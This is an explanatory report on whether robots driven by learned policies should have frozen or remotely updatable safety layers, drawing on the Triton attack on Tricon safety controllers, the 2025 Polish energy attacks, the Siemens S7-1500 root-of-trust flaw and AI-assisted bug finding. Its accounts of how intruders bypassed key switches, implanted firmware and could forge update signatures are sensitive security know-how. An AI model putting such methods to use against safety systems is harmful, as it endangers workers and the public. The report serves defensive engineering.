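# Fixed safety layers and remote software updates in robots run by learned policies

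## What can be frozen in a robot, and what can be updated

A learned policy is a trained model that turns a robot's sensor readings, and sometimes written instructions, into motor commands. Nobody can tell by inspecting such a model what it will do in every situation, so makers commonly add a safety layer, which is separate hardware or software that can block, change or replace the policy's commands to prevent harm. Makers also keep improving the policy after selling the robot and send new versions over a network. These remote, or over-the-air, updates can include new model weights, new program code or both. Each maker has to decide whether remote updates can also change the safety layer, or whether to freeze it so that nobody can change it after the robot leaves the factory.

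Robots run by learned policies already work for paying customers. The Warsaw robotics company Nomagic (2026) announced in May that it was bringing vision-language-action models into the live warehouses of the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Nomagic's model is meant for cases in which a robot gets stuck and needs human help. The company has roughly halved the rate of requests for such help, according to Fortune's *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026). Improvements of that size give a manufacturer good reason to keep sending new weights to its robots.

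### One command on its way to the motor

When a warehouse arm lifts a box out of a bin, its policy processes camera images many times a second and outputs one number for each joint, which the robot's computer scales into target angles. Those targets should be checked before they reach the motor drive, the electronics that feed current to the motors. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a documentation page from a research toolkit for training robots in simulation, lists the checks. The toolkit's example robot is a humanoid, but most of the checks apply equally well to an arm.

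Suppose the policy outputs a target elbow angle of 110 degrees. The safety layer first checks that the command has the right number of values and that all of them are finite, because a faulty model can output something that is not a number. It then compares the target with the elbow's permitted range. If the range ends at 90 degrees, the layer lowers the target to 90. It also limits the size of each step. If the previous command was 70 degrees and the layer allows a change of 5 degrees at a time, it sends 75 to the drive. Another limit restricts how fast the target may move. If a watchdog timer detects that no new command has arrived in time, the layer holds the last safe target or stops the arm. The operator's stop button acts directly on the drive and disables the motors whatever the policy is doing.

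None of these checks depends on what the arm is holding or why it is moving. This keeps the layer small, but it also means the layer will allow a slow, in-range movement that presses a box against somebody's hand. UniLabSim recommends testing the layer alone before connecting it to anything, by sending it an invalid number, sending it an out-of-range target, and cutting off the commands midway, then watching how it responds. These tests don't involve a policy, so their results still hold when the policy changes.

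### Safety functions and safe states

Machine-safety engineers divide the work of a safety layer into safety functions. The standard ISO 12100 defines a safety function as a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Apfeld, Hauke and Otto (2015) explain in *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6*, a guide from the research institute of the German accident insurers, that a usable definition of each safety function names the triggering event, the reaction, and the dangerous part of the machine. In their example, when someone opens the front safety door of a lathe, a particular axis must come to a controlled stop within 800 milliseconds. For the warehouse arm, the triggering event might be a person stepping through a light curtain.

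The reaction must bring the machine to a safe state, a condition it can hold without causing harm. The simplest reaction is "safe torque off", in which the controller cuts the power so the motors can no longer push. Its great advantage is that an ordinary power failure usually leads to the same safe state. But safe torque off does not suit every machine. The lathe must keep its workpiece in position, so Apfeld and colleagues specify a stop that leaves the motor powered and holding. A warehouse arm can generally rest on its brakes, though a suction gripper that loses its vacuum will drop the box.

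Cutting the power to a humanoid is itself dangerous. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, give the average weight of current models as 66 kilograms and warn that engineers must assume a locked pose is unstable, because the robot may topple onto someone nearby even with every joint braked and the power off. ISO, the international standards body, has so far produced only a committee draft of separate safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced.

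A humanoid's emergency stop needs a working controller. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, use a fallback controller that takes over from the policy and brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a neural network to stop the robot. In simulation, it successfully halted a Unitree G1 humanoid from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and fell somewhere between 2 and 3. Many of those starting positions are more athletic than warehouse work requires. Even so, a maker who freezes this network instead of a simple, well-understood relay also freezes a failure rate of about one stop in 28 under the test conditions.

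### Degrees of changeability

Several arrangements fall between a safety layer that nobody can alter and one that the maker can alter at will. The most rigid of these is the hard-wired circuit. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* describes one on a common make of factory arm. If a wire in the emergency-stop circuit is cut, the arm immediately begins a stop that removes motor power. Rewiring such a circuit requires a person with tools at the machine.

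Read-only memory holds software that the chip factory fixes in the silicon. The first code a phone's processor runs when it powers up is usually of this type, and the maker can correct it only by replacing the chip.

Other software can be changed only when a physical key is set to a certain position. Some safety PLCs work this way. These are industrial computers, built with redundancy, that monitor a process and shut it down when it crosses limits. A key switch is weaker protection than freezing the software, because it works only as long as staff keep the key in the position that blocks changes.

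Remote updates change a robot's software without anyone having to visit the machine. In the more cautious form, the robot installs only software that carries the maker's digital signature, and only after the owner agrees, as with a new operating system on a phone. In the silent form, updates install without the owner's consent, and the owner may never notice, as with many web browsers. With silent updates, whoever controls the maker's signing key and update server can change every robot in the fleet at once.

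One safety layer can combine several of these arrangements. NVIDIA describes its Halos safety system for robots as a stack, with a hardware platform at the bottom and a safety operating system and applications above it. A maker could freeze the lower parts of such a stack and allow updates to the upper parts.

The safety code is also distinct from its settings. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* lists limits on joint position and speed, and planes that the tool may not cross. Every arm of a given model enforces these limits with the same code, but the values have to suit the site, because one arm may work behind a fence and another beside people. Manufacturers protect the values in different ways. Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* describes a separate password for the safety board, and Universal Robots' *UR5 User Manual* describes both a password lock and a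 safety checksum, a short code computed from the settings that lets an inspector notice a change.

Freezing the code but leaving the settings open gives only partial protection. An intruder who raises a speed limit from 0.25 to 2.5 metres per second disables the safety function without changing the program. The limits can also change without an attack. In UniLabSim's example, one automatically generated settings file holds both the scale factor for the policy's output and the joint limits for the safety checks. UniLabSim recommends that hardware controllers read this file, which avoids copying errors. But if a maker ships a new file with each new policy, every policy update can change the limits meant to constrain the policy.

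### How a remote update works

Designs differ in detail, but a careful remote update goes roughly as follows.

1. Engineers build the new code or model weights into a single file and give it a version number.
2. The maker signs the file. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs that fingerprint with a private key that nobody else should hold.
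3. A server distributes the file and its signature. Many makers start with a small group of devices, so that a fault shows up before the whole fleet has it.
4. The robot recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature against the maker's public key. This check has to begin from something an attacker cannot swap out. Engineers call it the root of trust: the first code or hardware that a device relies on to check that all later software is genuine.
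5. The robot writes the new version to a spare partition, a second area of its storage. The running version stays intact, so a power cut halfway through spoils only the spare copy.
6. The robot enters a safe state and restarts from the new partition on a trial basis. An arm can wait on its brakes, whereas a humanoid has to sit down or hang from a stand first.
7. If the new version crashes or fails its self-tests, the robot rolls back to the old partition.
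8. If the new version passes, the robot raises a stored minimum version number and from then on refuses anything lower. Without this step an attacker could reinstall an old version that is perfectly genuine, correctly signed and known to be flawed.

The last two steps can conflict. If the robot raises the minimum version too early, it can't roll back to the old software. If a fault appears weeks after the robot has raised it, the owner can't go back, and the maker has to reissue the old code under a higher version number. The signature establishes who released the file, but a signed update can still be bad.

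### Two arguments and two questions

If the safety layer is frozen so that no update can reach it, neither a stolen signing key nor a careless release can change it, and the robot keeps the layer that engineers tested. This matters for certification because a safety assessment applies to a particular design, and changing the design puts the assessment in doubt. Universal Robots, for example, builds each of its safety functions to "Performance Level d", which corresponds to a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour. A frozen layer also keeps working if the maker goes bankrupt or shuts down its servers.

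The main reason to allow updates is that the design itself may contain mistakes. Failure rates per hour describe parts that break at random, but a programming error is in every unit from the day of sale until somebody removes it. The standard behind those performance levels assumes a working life of 20 years, as Apfeld and colleagues note, and over that time researchers will find flaws, owners will move robots to new sites, and policies will acquire new skills. If a frozen layer has a known flaw, the owner can only replace the hardware, retire the robot or put up with the flaw. The argument for updates is stronger for humanoids. Prather and Keller report that no test methods yet exist for validating a safety function that keeps a robot balanced, so a maker who froze one now would lock it in for decades without an agreed way to check it.

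These arguments concern whether the safety layer should be changeable, and by whom. Some designs fix a few limits permanently and let the rest change. Whether a safety layer can constrain a policy that keeps changing is a separate question, and it belongs to control engineering more than to security. Control theorists have proved that a fixed layer can keep any policy within bounds under certain conditions. A real robot has to meet those conditions for the proof to apply, so a frozen layer can still fail to contain an updated policy.

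Work on stopping humanoid robots illustrates the difficulty. Sun and colleagues trained their monitor, which estimates whether the robot could stop safely from its present state, for a known task and environment. A new policy that brought the robot into unfamiliar postures would require retraining the monitor. Long and colleagues tried to avoid this with a stop controller that receives no information about the task, so whether it can halt the robot depends only on the controller and the robot's state. When they trained the system on states from a walking policy and tested it on states from a policy that imitates human movements, the robot fell in 1.31% of cases. When they swapped the two policies, it fell in 7.99%, so the choice of training states still mattered.

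The policy also determines which states the robot gets into. Long and colleagues triggered stops at the riskiest moments of 59 simulated movement sequences that included walking, dancing, fighting and running. Only 9 of 510 stops failed in the sequences their system had rated easiest, but all 30 failed in the three it had rated hardest. An update that taught a robot to move in those harder ways would leave the frozen stop controller unchanged but make it far less likely to work. A speed cap in the frozen layer would keep later policies out of many such states, but it would also prevent the robot from ever running.

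## The 2017 attack on a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, intruders planted their own code in the safety PLCs at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. These controllers shut the plant down in an emergency, and their key switches did not keep the intruders out. Official American accounts do not name the plant, but E&E News identified it in 2019. Investigators call the malware Triton, TRISIS or HatMan. According to the security firm Midnight Blue, it was the first publicly known malware aimed at industrial safety controllers.

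The controllers were Tricons, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line. In a plant like this one, a Tricon stops the flow or heating of gases when a temperature or pressure becomes dangerous. It works separately from the control system that runs the plant day to day. Jack Rhysider, who interviewed two of the investigators for his podcast *Darknet Diaries*, reports that the affected Tricons guarded the plant's burners and its sulfur recovery unit. One danger there is hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill almost instantly.

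### Three processors and one program

Each Tricon has three main processor modules that run the same control program in parallel. Each module has its own input and output channels, and they share no clock or power regulation. At regular intervals they compare data over a dedicated link. If one module's data differs from that of the other two, the controller uses the majority value and corrects the third, as Midnight Blue explains. A module that produces different outputs from its neighbours counts as faulty and is automatically taken out of service, according to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by Dragos, an industrial security company that obtained the malware.

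If each of the three modules independently gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no output such as "close the valve" with probability *p*, the majority vote is wrong only when at least two modules are wrong. This happens with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is one in a thousand, the vote is wrong about three times in a million, while a single module is wrong over 300 times as often.

Voting among the three modules protects a plant only when the modules fail independently, as when a part breaks in one of them. If engineers load a program with a mistake in it, all three modules run the mistake and agree on the wrong output. A malicious program has the same effect. Protection against bad programs therefore has to come from controlling who can load them.

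### The key switch

On the Tricon, that control was a physical key with four positions. The table is based on Midnight Blue's description and ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), the US government's first analysis of the malware.

| Position | What the controller permits |
|---|---|
| RUN | Normal operation. Nobody can load a program. Outside systems can read values but cannot write them, unless the plant's own control program contains a block that allows it. |
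| REMOTE | Outside systems can also write to the program's variables. Nobody can load a program. |
| PROGRAM | Engineers can load and check control programs from a workstation. |
| STOP | The controller stops reading its inputs, halts the program and sets outputs to zero, except those designed to hold their last value. The engineering software can override this position. |

At Petro Rabigh, at least six controllers had their keys set to PROGRAM while the plant was running normally. According to Rhysider, the walk from the control room to the controllers took ten minutes. To change a program, an engineer had to walk out, turn the key, walk back and make the change, then make a second round trip to return the key to RUN. Skipping the second trip halved the 40 minutes of walking and had no visible effect on the plant. The system raised an alert about the key position every day, and the operators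 cleared it each time. Rhysider puts this down to laziness but admits that he is guessing.

ICS-CERT offers a more forgiving explanation. Conditions in a plant change, so engineers may have to reprogram its safety systems fairly often, and a key can rarely stay in RUN permanently. Turning keys would be even more work with robots. In a warehouse with 200 arms, technicians would have to turn 200 keys before an update and again afterward, and any key they forgot to turn back would leave an arm open to changes.

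### What the malware changed

E&E News reports that the intruders came in through a poorly configured firewall and moved from the company's office network to the workstation that engineers used to program the Tricons. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that the protocol between the workstation and the controllers required no authentication or encryption.

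The malware sent its code to the controller as an ordinary program change, which a Tricon can accept without stopping. Up to that point, the maintenance route was working as designed. The new program then used a flaw in the firmware, the built-in software that runs underneath the plant's control program, to gain higher privileges. With those it wrote an implant into the copy of the firmware running in memory. It also altered a check that compares the running copy with the stored one.

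Once the implant was in place, an intruder on the safety network could read and change the controller's memory and run any code there. CISA found that this worked with the key in any position, including RUN, though its testers confirmed it on a version of the implant in which they had fixed some known bugs. Turning the key back to RUN would have blocked new program changes through the normal route but would not have stopped the implant.

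The Tricon's firmware therefore enforced the position of the physical key switch, so an intruder who changed the firmware could bypass the switch. A switch that physically disconnected the programming link would have kept working, although the plant might have lost the data it collected over the same link.

Accounts differ on how permanent the stored firmware was. ICS-CERT describes the stored copy as immutable because it sits in programmable read-only memory. Midnight Blue writes that this model, the Tricon 3008, keeps its firmware in flash memory and that engineers can upgrade it through a network port on the front panel, whereas on older models they had to swap chips by hand. Either way, the malware changed only the running copy. CISA notes that a full reset removes the changes, but operators have little reason to reset a controller they believe is healthy. A robot maker who puts safety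 code in read-only memory has the same problem if the robot copies that code into ordinary memory before running it, because the running copy can still be changed.

### How the plant discovered the intrusion

In June 2017, a Tricon safety controller took part of the plant offline for no obvious reason. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the unit on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted. Analysts who spoke to E&E News regard this as a missed chance to catch the intruders two months sooner.

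At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, the safety systems shut down part of the plant again. The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware. Several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. According to Midnight Blue, the reported cause was a failed validation check between the three processor modules. This fits CISA's laboratory tests, in which at least one main processor faulted when the malware tried more than once to write its program.

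The investigators at first suspected an insider. Julian Gutmanis, one of the two Rhysider interviewed, says his team compared the program on the engineering workstation with the one on the controllers and found discrepancies in the inputs and outputs. They traced the activity to someone logging in from outside and found the malware's files on the workstation. Part of the plant had been down for more than a week, but management had restarted it before Gutmanis arrived because every idle day was expensive.

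So a mechanism designed to catch broken hardware exposed an attack. Dragos argued at the time that a breach of a safety controller's security does not necessarily make the plant unsafe, as long as the controller still fails safe. The Tricons did fail safe, which counts in favour of the design, but this depended on the attackers' mistakes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the attackers meant the safety system to work unsafely while appearing normal, and that a fault caused by the malware set off both shutdowns. No court has tested those allegations. If they are right, better-written malware might have stayed on the controllers until a real emergency.

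Investigators never recovered a final, destructive piece of code, so what the intruders planned to do with the controllers is still unknown. The implant alone would not have caused an explosion. ICS-CERT points out that safety systems do not directly control the process, so a disabled one does no harm while the process behaves correctly. The danger comes when the process and the safety system fail together, and at Petro Rabigh the intruders had also reached the ordinary control system. If a robot maker sends policy and safety-layer updates from one server and signs them with one key, an attacker could compromise both much more easily.

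Dragos also stressed that the attack would be hard to repeat elsewhere. Every plant sets up its safety system differently, so causing physical damage takes detailed knowledge of that plant. Robots have less of this protection because thousands of arms of the same model share the same joints, limits and software. An attack developed on one arm could work on most of the others.

### Repairs, and flaws that the key did not block

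Schneider Electric fixed the firmware flaw in version 11.3 of the Tricon, released in June 2018, and later recommended version 11.4 of a newer model, the Tricon CX. It also offered to check customers' controllers for the malware and remove it. According to CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon* (2018), the company also advised customers to isolate the safety network, lock the controllers in cabinets, never leave them in PROGRAM mode, and display an alarm whenever the key is in that position. Petro Rabigh already had such alerts, but its operators had been dismissing them.

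Newer controllers also use digital certificates so a controller and a workstation can verify each other. In its malware analysis, CISA calls this a stop-gap at best. The certificates are stored on the programming workstation, so an intruder who controls it, as the Triton attackers did, could use them to sign malicious changes.

The attack did not test the key switch, because the six keys had been left in PROGRAM. According to CISA's advisory, the malware needs the key in that position to install itself, and Dragos noted that nobody can make arbitrary changes to a controller's logic in RUN. Had someone at Petro Rabigh turned the keys back to RUN, the attack would have failed at the first step, despite the firmware flaw and the unauthenticated protocol. Few software defences offer as much protection against an attacker with these resources.

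Later research weakened that reply. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* describes two flaws in the Tricon's communication module, the card that connects the controller to a network. One lets an intruder disable the module, although the safety logic may keep running, and the other lets an intruder replace the module's firmware. Both work with the key in RUN, because the key protects the main processors and the module runs its own software. An intruder could leave malware on the module and wait for an engineer to turn the key for legitimate work. The module also sits between the controller and the computers that monitor it, so the malware could hide the changes it made. Dragos expects similar weaknesses in other makers' safety controllers that use add-on network cards.

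Schneider Electric had already fixed both flaws when Dragos reported them, but had not documented them, so owners deciding whether an upgrade was worth the cost and downtime had no way of knowing that it fixed these flaws.

If Schneider Electric had frozen only the Tricon's stored firmware, the attack would still have worked, because the malware changed the copy in memory. The flaw it used would also have been permanent, a known problem with read-only chips. Freezing the plant's control program as well would have closed the route that the intruders took, but it would also have stopped engineers from adjusting the safety limits each time the process changed. They had to do this so often that they had stopped turning the key back.

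Schneider Electric's existing update process was slow. Owners arranged upgrades through a local support representative, so each plant chose whether and when to upgrade. In March 2022, almost four years after the fix, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and vulnerable. Remote updates could have reached those controllers sooner, but attackers have also used industrial software updates to spread malware. US prosecutors allege that between 2012 and 2014 officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) broke into control-system software companies and hid malware called Havex in their legitimate updates. Installing those updates promptly, which is normally good security practice, would have exposed customers to the malware. The Justice Department says the group infected more than 17,000 devices through this and other methods.

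### Attacks on Polish energy sites in 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million people. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, describes the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson. At the farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each site to the grid. These contain remote terminal units, through which the grid operator monitors and controls the site, and protection relays, which have roughly the same role as a robot's safety layer. The relays detect electrical faults and isolate them.

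Most of the farms used terminal units made by Hitachi. The attackers logged in with a default account that had permission to change the firmware and uploaded a corrupted version that made the devices restart endlessly. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them. CERT Polska estimates that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. According to an alert from the US agency CISA, quoted by CyberScoop, the damage included corrupted firmware, and the operator could no longer monitor or control the farms as intended.

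Hitachi had a defence against this, a secure update feature that checks the digital signature on new firmware before installing it. The feature arrived in version 13.2.1, and owners had to switch it on. Of the four firmware versions CERT Polska found on the attacked units, only 13.5.2 was recent enough to include it, and no owner had turned it on. Even if they had, attackers could have bypassed the check through a flaw that Hitachi did not fix until version 13.7.7. Owners of the older units would have needed one update to get signature checking and another to make it reliable, so a unit frozen with its original firmware would never have had the feature. But if freezing had also disabled firmware uploads, the corrupted file could not have been installed.

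In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays. They used another default account to delete files that the relays needed, and the relays shut down and could not restart. CERT Polska says the account would have been disabled automatically if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. The Tricons stopped the process they were guarding when they detected a fault, but the Polish farms kept generating after their relays failed. A machine that keeps running without its safety layer is far more dangerous than one that stops when the layer fails.

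Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blames a group linked to the FSB's Center 16, whose officers US prosecutors charged over Havex. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes a further attack on the same day, at a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska, the attackers reached the plant through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote equipment. Plant staff reported that the intruders had switched three Siemens controllers to STOP and set a password that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. These were ordinary process controllers rather than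 safety PLCs. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, but customers did not lose heat or power. The plant at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance at the time, much as Schneider Electric's specialists had treated the first shutdown at Petro Rabigh as a malfunction.

The password feature is meant to protect a controller from unauthorised changes, but in this attack it locked out the owners. The operators recovered by resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. This kept the outage short but erased the logs that investigators would have used to reconstruct the attack.

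## Flaws in code that cannot be changed

Resetting a controller to factory settings, as the operators of the Polish plant did, only helps if the code that starts the controller is genuine. Devices usually check each piece of software before running it, but there is no earlier code to check the first piece. Manufacturers therefore often put this first piece in read-only memory, where neither they nor an intruder can alter it.

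When such a device powers up, the read-only code loads the next program, the bootloader, from ordinary storage and verifies the maker's signature on it. The bootloader then checks the operating system, which checks the applications. On a robot, these include the learned policy. Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, says the chain's purpose is to establish trust in the device's settings and in all the code that can change.

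The maker's public key also needs protection, because an attacker who replaced it could sign firmware with their own key. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller stores fingerprints of the permitted keys in one-time-programmable memory, where a bit cannot be reset once it is set.

### The missing root of trust in Siemens controllers

In January 2023, Siemens and the security firm Red Balloon Security disclosed a hardware flaw in more than 100 models of the S7-1500, a common industrial controller. Some are safety PLCs, which Siemens marks with an F in the model name.

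Red Balloon Security's *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series* describes a flaw in how these controllers protected their firmware. Siemens encrypted the firmware, and the controller decrypted it at every start. To get the decryption keys, the controller sent data from the firmware's header to a separate security chip. The chip combined this data with an internal master key and returned a seed, from which the controller derived the keys. The chip responded only to a device that had a shared secret, but the controller kept that secret in storage that an attacker could read. An attacker with the secret could tap the chip's wiring or remove the chip from the board, then use the chip to generate keys for modified firmware.

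This kind of encryption hides the firmware but does not prove who wrote it. The same key encrypts and decrypts, so anyone who can derive the key can produce firmware that the controller will run. A public key, by contrast, can verify a signature but not create one. The S7-1500 checked the integrity of its firmware, but the code for that check was in the firmware itself, so an attacker could leave it out. The modified firmware would survive a restart, unlike the Triton implant, and could block official updates without the owner noticing.

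Siemens scored the flaw's severity at 4.6 out of 10 because an attacker has to tamper physically with the controller, although CISA's *Siemens S7-1500 CPU devices* rates the attack as low in complexity. Red Balloon calls the flaw critical. An attacker can use one controller to generate valid keys for most firmware in the series, so they could buy a unit, prepare the firmware, and install it on someone else's controller through a separate, remotely exploitable flaw. The low score is reasonable for a plant whose controllers have no such second flaw, but no owner can be sure that this will stay true for the next 20 years.

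Siemens plans no fix for the existing units. It advises owners to let only trusted staff near them, for example by locking them in cabinets. It also sells new hardware with a different start-up check. By January 2025, two years after the disclosure, the company listed 38 new hardware versions and was still working on others.

The flaw arose because Siemens had made too little of the code unchangeable. Siemens' *SSA-482757* (2023) describes it as a missing immutable root of trust. A correct signature check in read-only memory would have stopped the modified firmware, but no update could add one because the mistake was in the hardware.

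The 2019 flaw in iPhones was a mistake in the read-only code itself. A researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a method for taking control of the start-up code in models from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. Apple could not repair those phones, though its newer chips were not affected. The attacker had to connect a cable to the phone and repeat the attack after each restart.

### How much physical access limits the harm

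When a device has a flaw in code that cannot be changed, locking up the device is often adequate protection, because an attack that requires physical access is slow to repeat. Tampering with 200 robot arms in a warehouse would take 200 hours if each took an hour, all in a building with staff and cameras, while a malicious remote update could reach all of them in minutes.

This protection depends on where the robot works. A locked cabinet suits a controller that nobody needs to touch, but a delivery robot spends its day on public pavements, and a previous owner may have changed a household robot's firmware before selling it.

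It also depends on what an attacker can learn from one unit. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack on the Raspberry Pi chip in which researchers fired laser pulses at two spots and regained debugging access that the chip's settings had permanently disabled. They then read a secret from its one-time-programmable memory. The attack required about $250,000 of laboratory equipment and destructive preparation of the chip. Few thieves would spend that much to control one robot, but if every robot in a fleet held the same secret, the attacker could use it against all of them. Red Balloon recommended that Siemens encrypt its firmware with keys generated separately on each device, which would prevent this reuse.

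The chip Ledger Donjon attacked was already a revised version. Raspberry Pi had invited researchers to attack the original in 2024 and released the revision after they found several flaws. This improved the chips sold afterwards, but not those already in products.

### A signature algorithm that cannot be replaced

Read-only code can become unsafe even if it contains no mistakes. Code that checks firmware signatures has to contain an algorithm for doing so, commonly RSA or one based on elliptic curves. If someone finds a practical way to forge signatures under that algorithm, the device will accept forged firmware.

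The maker can repair only part of this. Suppose it sends out a new bootloader that also requires a signature from a stronger algorithm. An attacker who can write directly to the robot's storage can replace this bootloader with one that lacks the new requirement and carries a forged signature of the old type, then restart the robot. The read-only code will accept the replacement. The robot's running software can require the stronger signature before it stores an update, so an attacker who can only send files over the network would need a second flaw to gain control of that software, as with the Siemens controllers.

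The problem became more pressing in December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

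Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies brought the migration of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

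The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and gave broader advice, which Tsai also quotes: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." This is advice about what to prepare for and does not establish that both families are broken. The joint statement does not identify any affected robot, and a maker cannot use it to tell whether the signature check in a particular chip is at risk.

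Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA also wants organisations to be able to swap algorithms. Read-only code that supports only one algorithm prevents this. Newer algorithms can also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a chip maker who had already put HAWK in read-only memory would have had to redesign the chip.

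Designers can reduce the risk by freezing two unrelated algorithms and requiring a valid signature from each, so that an attacker has to break both. The code must not accept either signature alone, because an attacker would then need to break only the weaker algorithm. Two checks take more memory and start-up time than one, and each adds code that could contain a mistake.

A safety layer that accepts no updates avoids the problem because it has no update signature to forge. An attacker who broke the signature algorithm could still install a malicious policy on the robot, but that policy's commands would pass through the original safety layer. The cryptographic findings therefore support freezing the layer that limits the robot's movements, but count against freezing a single algorithm in the code that checks updates to everything else.

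### AI-found flaws in Caliptra

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that CHIPS Alliance develops for chips in cloud data centres. It combines read-only start-up code with firmware that owners can update. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) presented methods for finding logic bugs, which occur when a program breaks one of its own implicit rules, often without crashing. The company's researchers used these methods to find previously unknown flaws in Caliptra, macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the Caliptra flaw now has a patch. Correcting the source code protects future chips, but it helps existing ones only if the flaw is in the updatable firmware.

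Another Caliptra flaw published in 2026 was in firmware that can be updated. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, says the code misread a function's result, which let an attacker bypass the check on another processor's firmware during an update. An owner can remove the flaw by installing version 2.0.2 or 2.1.1, neither of which has it, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026).

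NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* describes a flaw in the read-only code, which accepted a memory address for new firmware during an update without checking that the address was the expected one. An attacker who had already compromised a neighbouring processor on the chip could change the firmware after Caliptra had verified it. The chip would then keep reporting the genuine version's fingerprint, as OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) explains, so a remote inspection would not detect the change. A company that had already made chips with this code would need to block the attack some other way or make new chips.

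A third flaw was in both the read-only code and the firmware, and OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) lists affected versions of each. The consequences are minor. Permission to unlock one chip for debugging may also work on other chips that share the same unlocking authority. But an update can fix the flaw only in the firmware.

### Cheaper bug-finding before and after release

AI makes it easier to search code for flaws, both for the maker before release and for attackers afterwards. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested models on 21 known bugs from widely used software. Anthropic gave each model the unrepaired source code and counted a bug as found if the model produced an input that made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently. When the models reviewed the code without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one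 bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Results improved greatly when the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to obey. Mythos 5 then found 20 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code and all 21 by attempting informal proofs of correctness. This is encouraging for makers of safety layers, because the rules for these layers are often simple. A rule such as "Never send the elbow a target above 90 degrees" is much easier to state than the intended behaviour of a database. But the test used known bugs in ordinary software, and a written rule does not help if the rule is wrong.

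Suppose a frozen layer contains *n* flaws. The maker's review finds each one with probability *q*, and attackers find each remaining flaw during the robot's life with probability *r*. The expected number that attackers find is *n*(1 − *q*)*r*.

Suppose the code starts with ten flaws. With weak tools on both sides, the maker might find each flaw before release with probability *q* = 0.3, and attackers might find each remaining flaw with probability *r* = 0.05. Attackers then find 0.35 flaws on average. If better tools raise *q* to 15 in 21, the rate Mythos 5.2 achieved without hints, and raise *r* to 0.5, the average rises to about 1.4, even though the maker ships code with far fewer flaws. If the maker also writes down the rules and finds 20 in 21, with *r* still at 0.5, the average falls to about 0.24. The two higher review rates come from Anthropic's tests, and the other numbers are invented.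 Better tools can either strengthen or weaken the case for freezing the code, depending on how thoroughly the maker uses them before release.

Attackers may have more trouble with robots than with the software in that test. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that language models work best on code resembling their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and are probably weakest on industrial control systems and older embedded devices. It adds that an attacker with expertise in such systems could make up for much of that weakness. Keeping the code private may therefore delay attackers, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes while the maker can still correct them.

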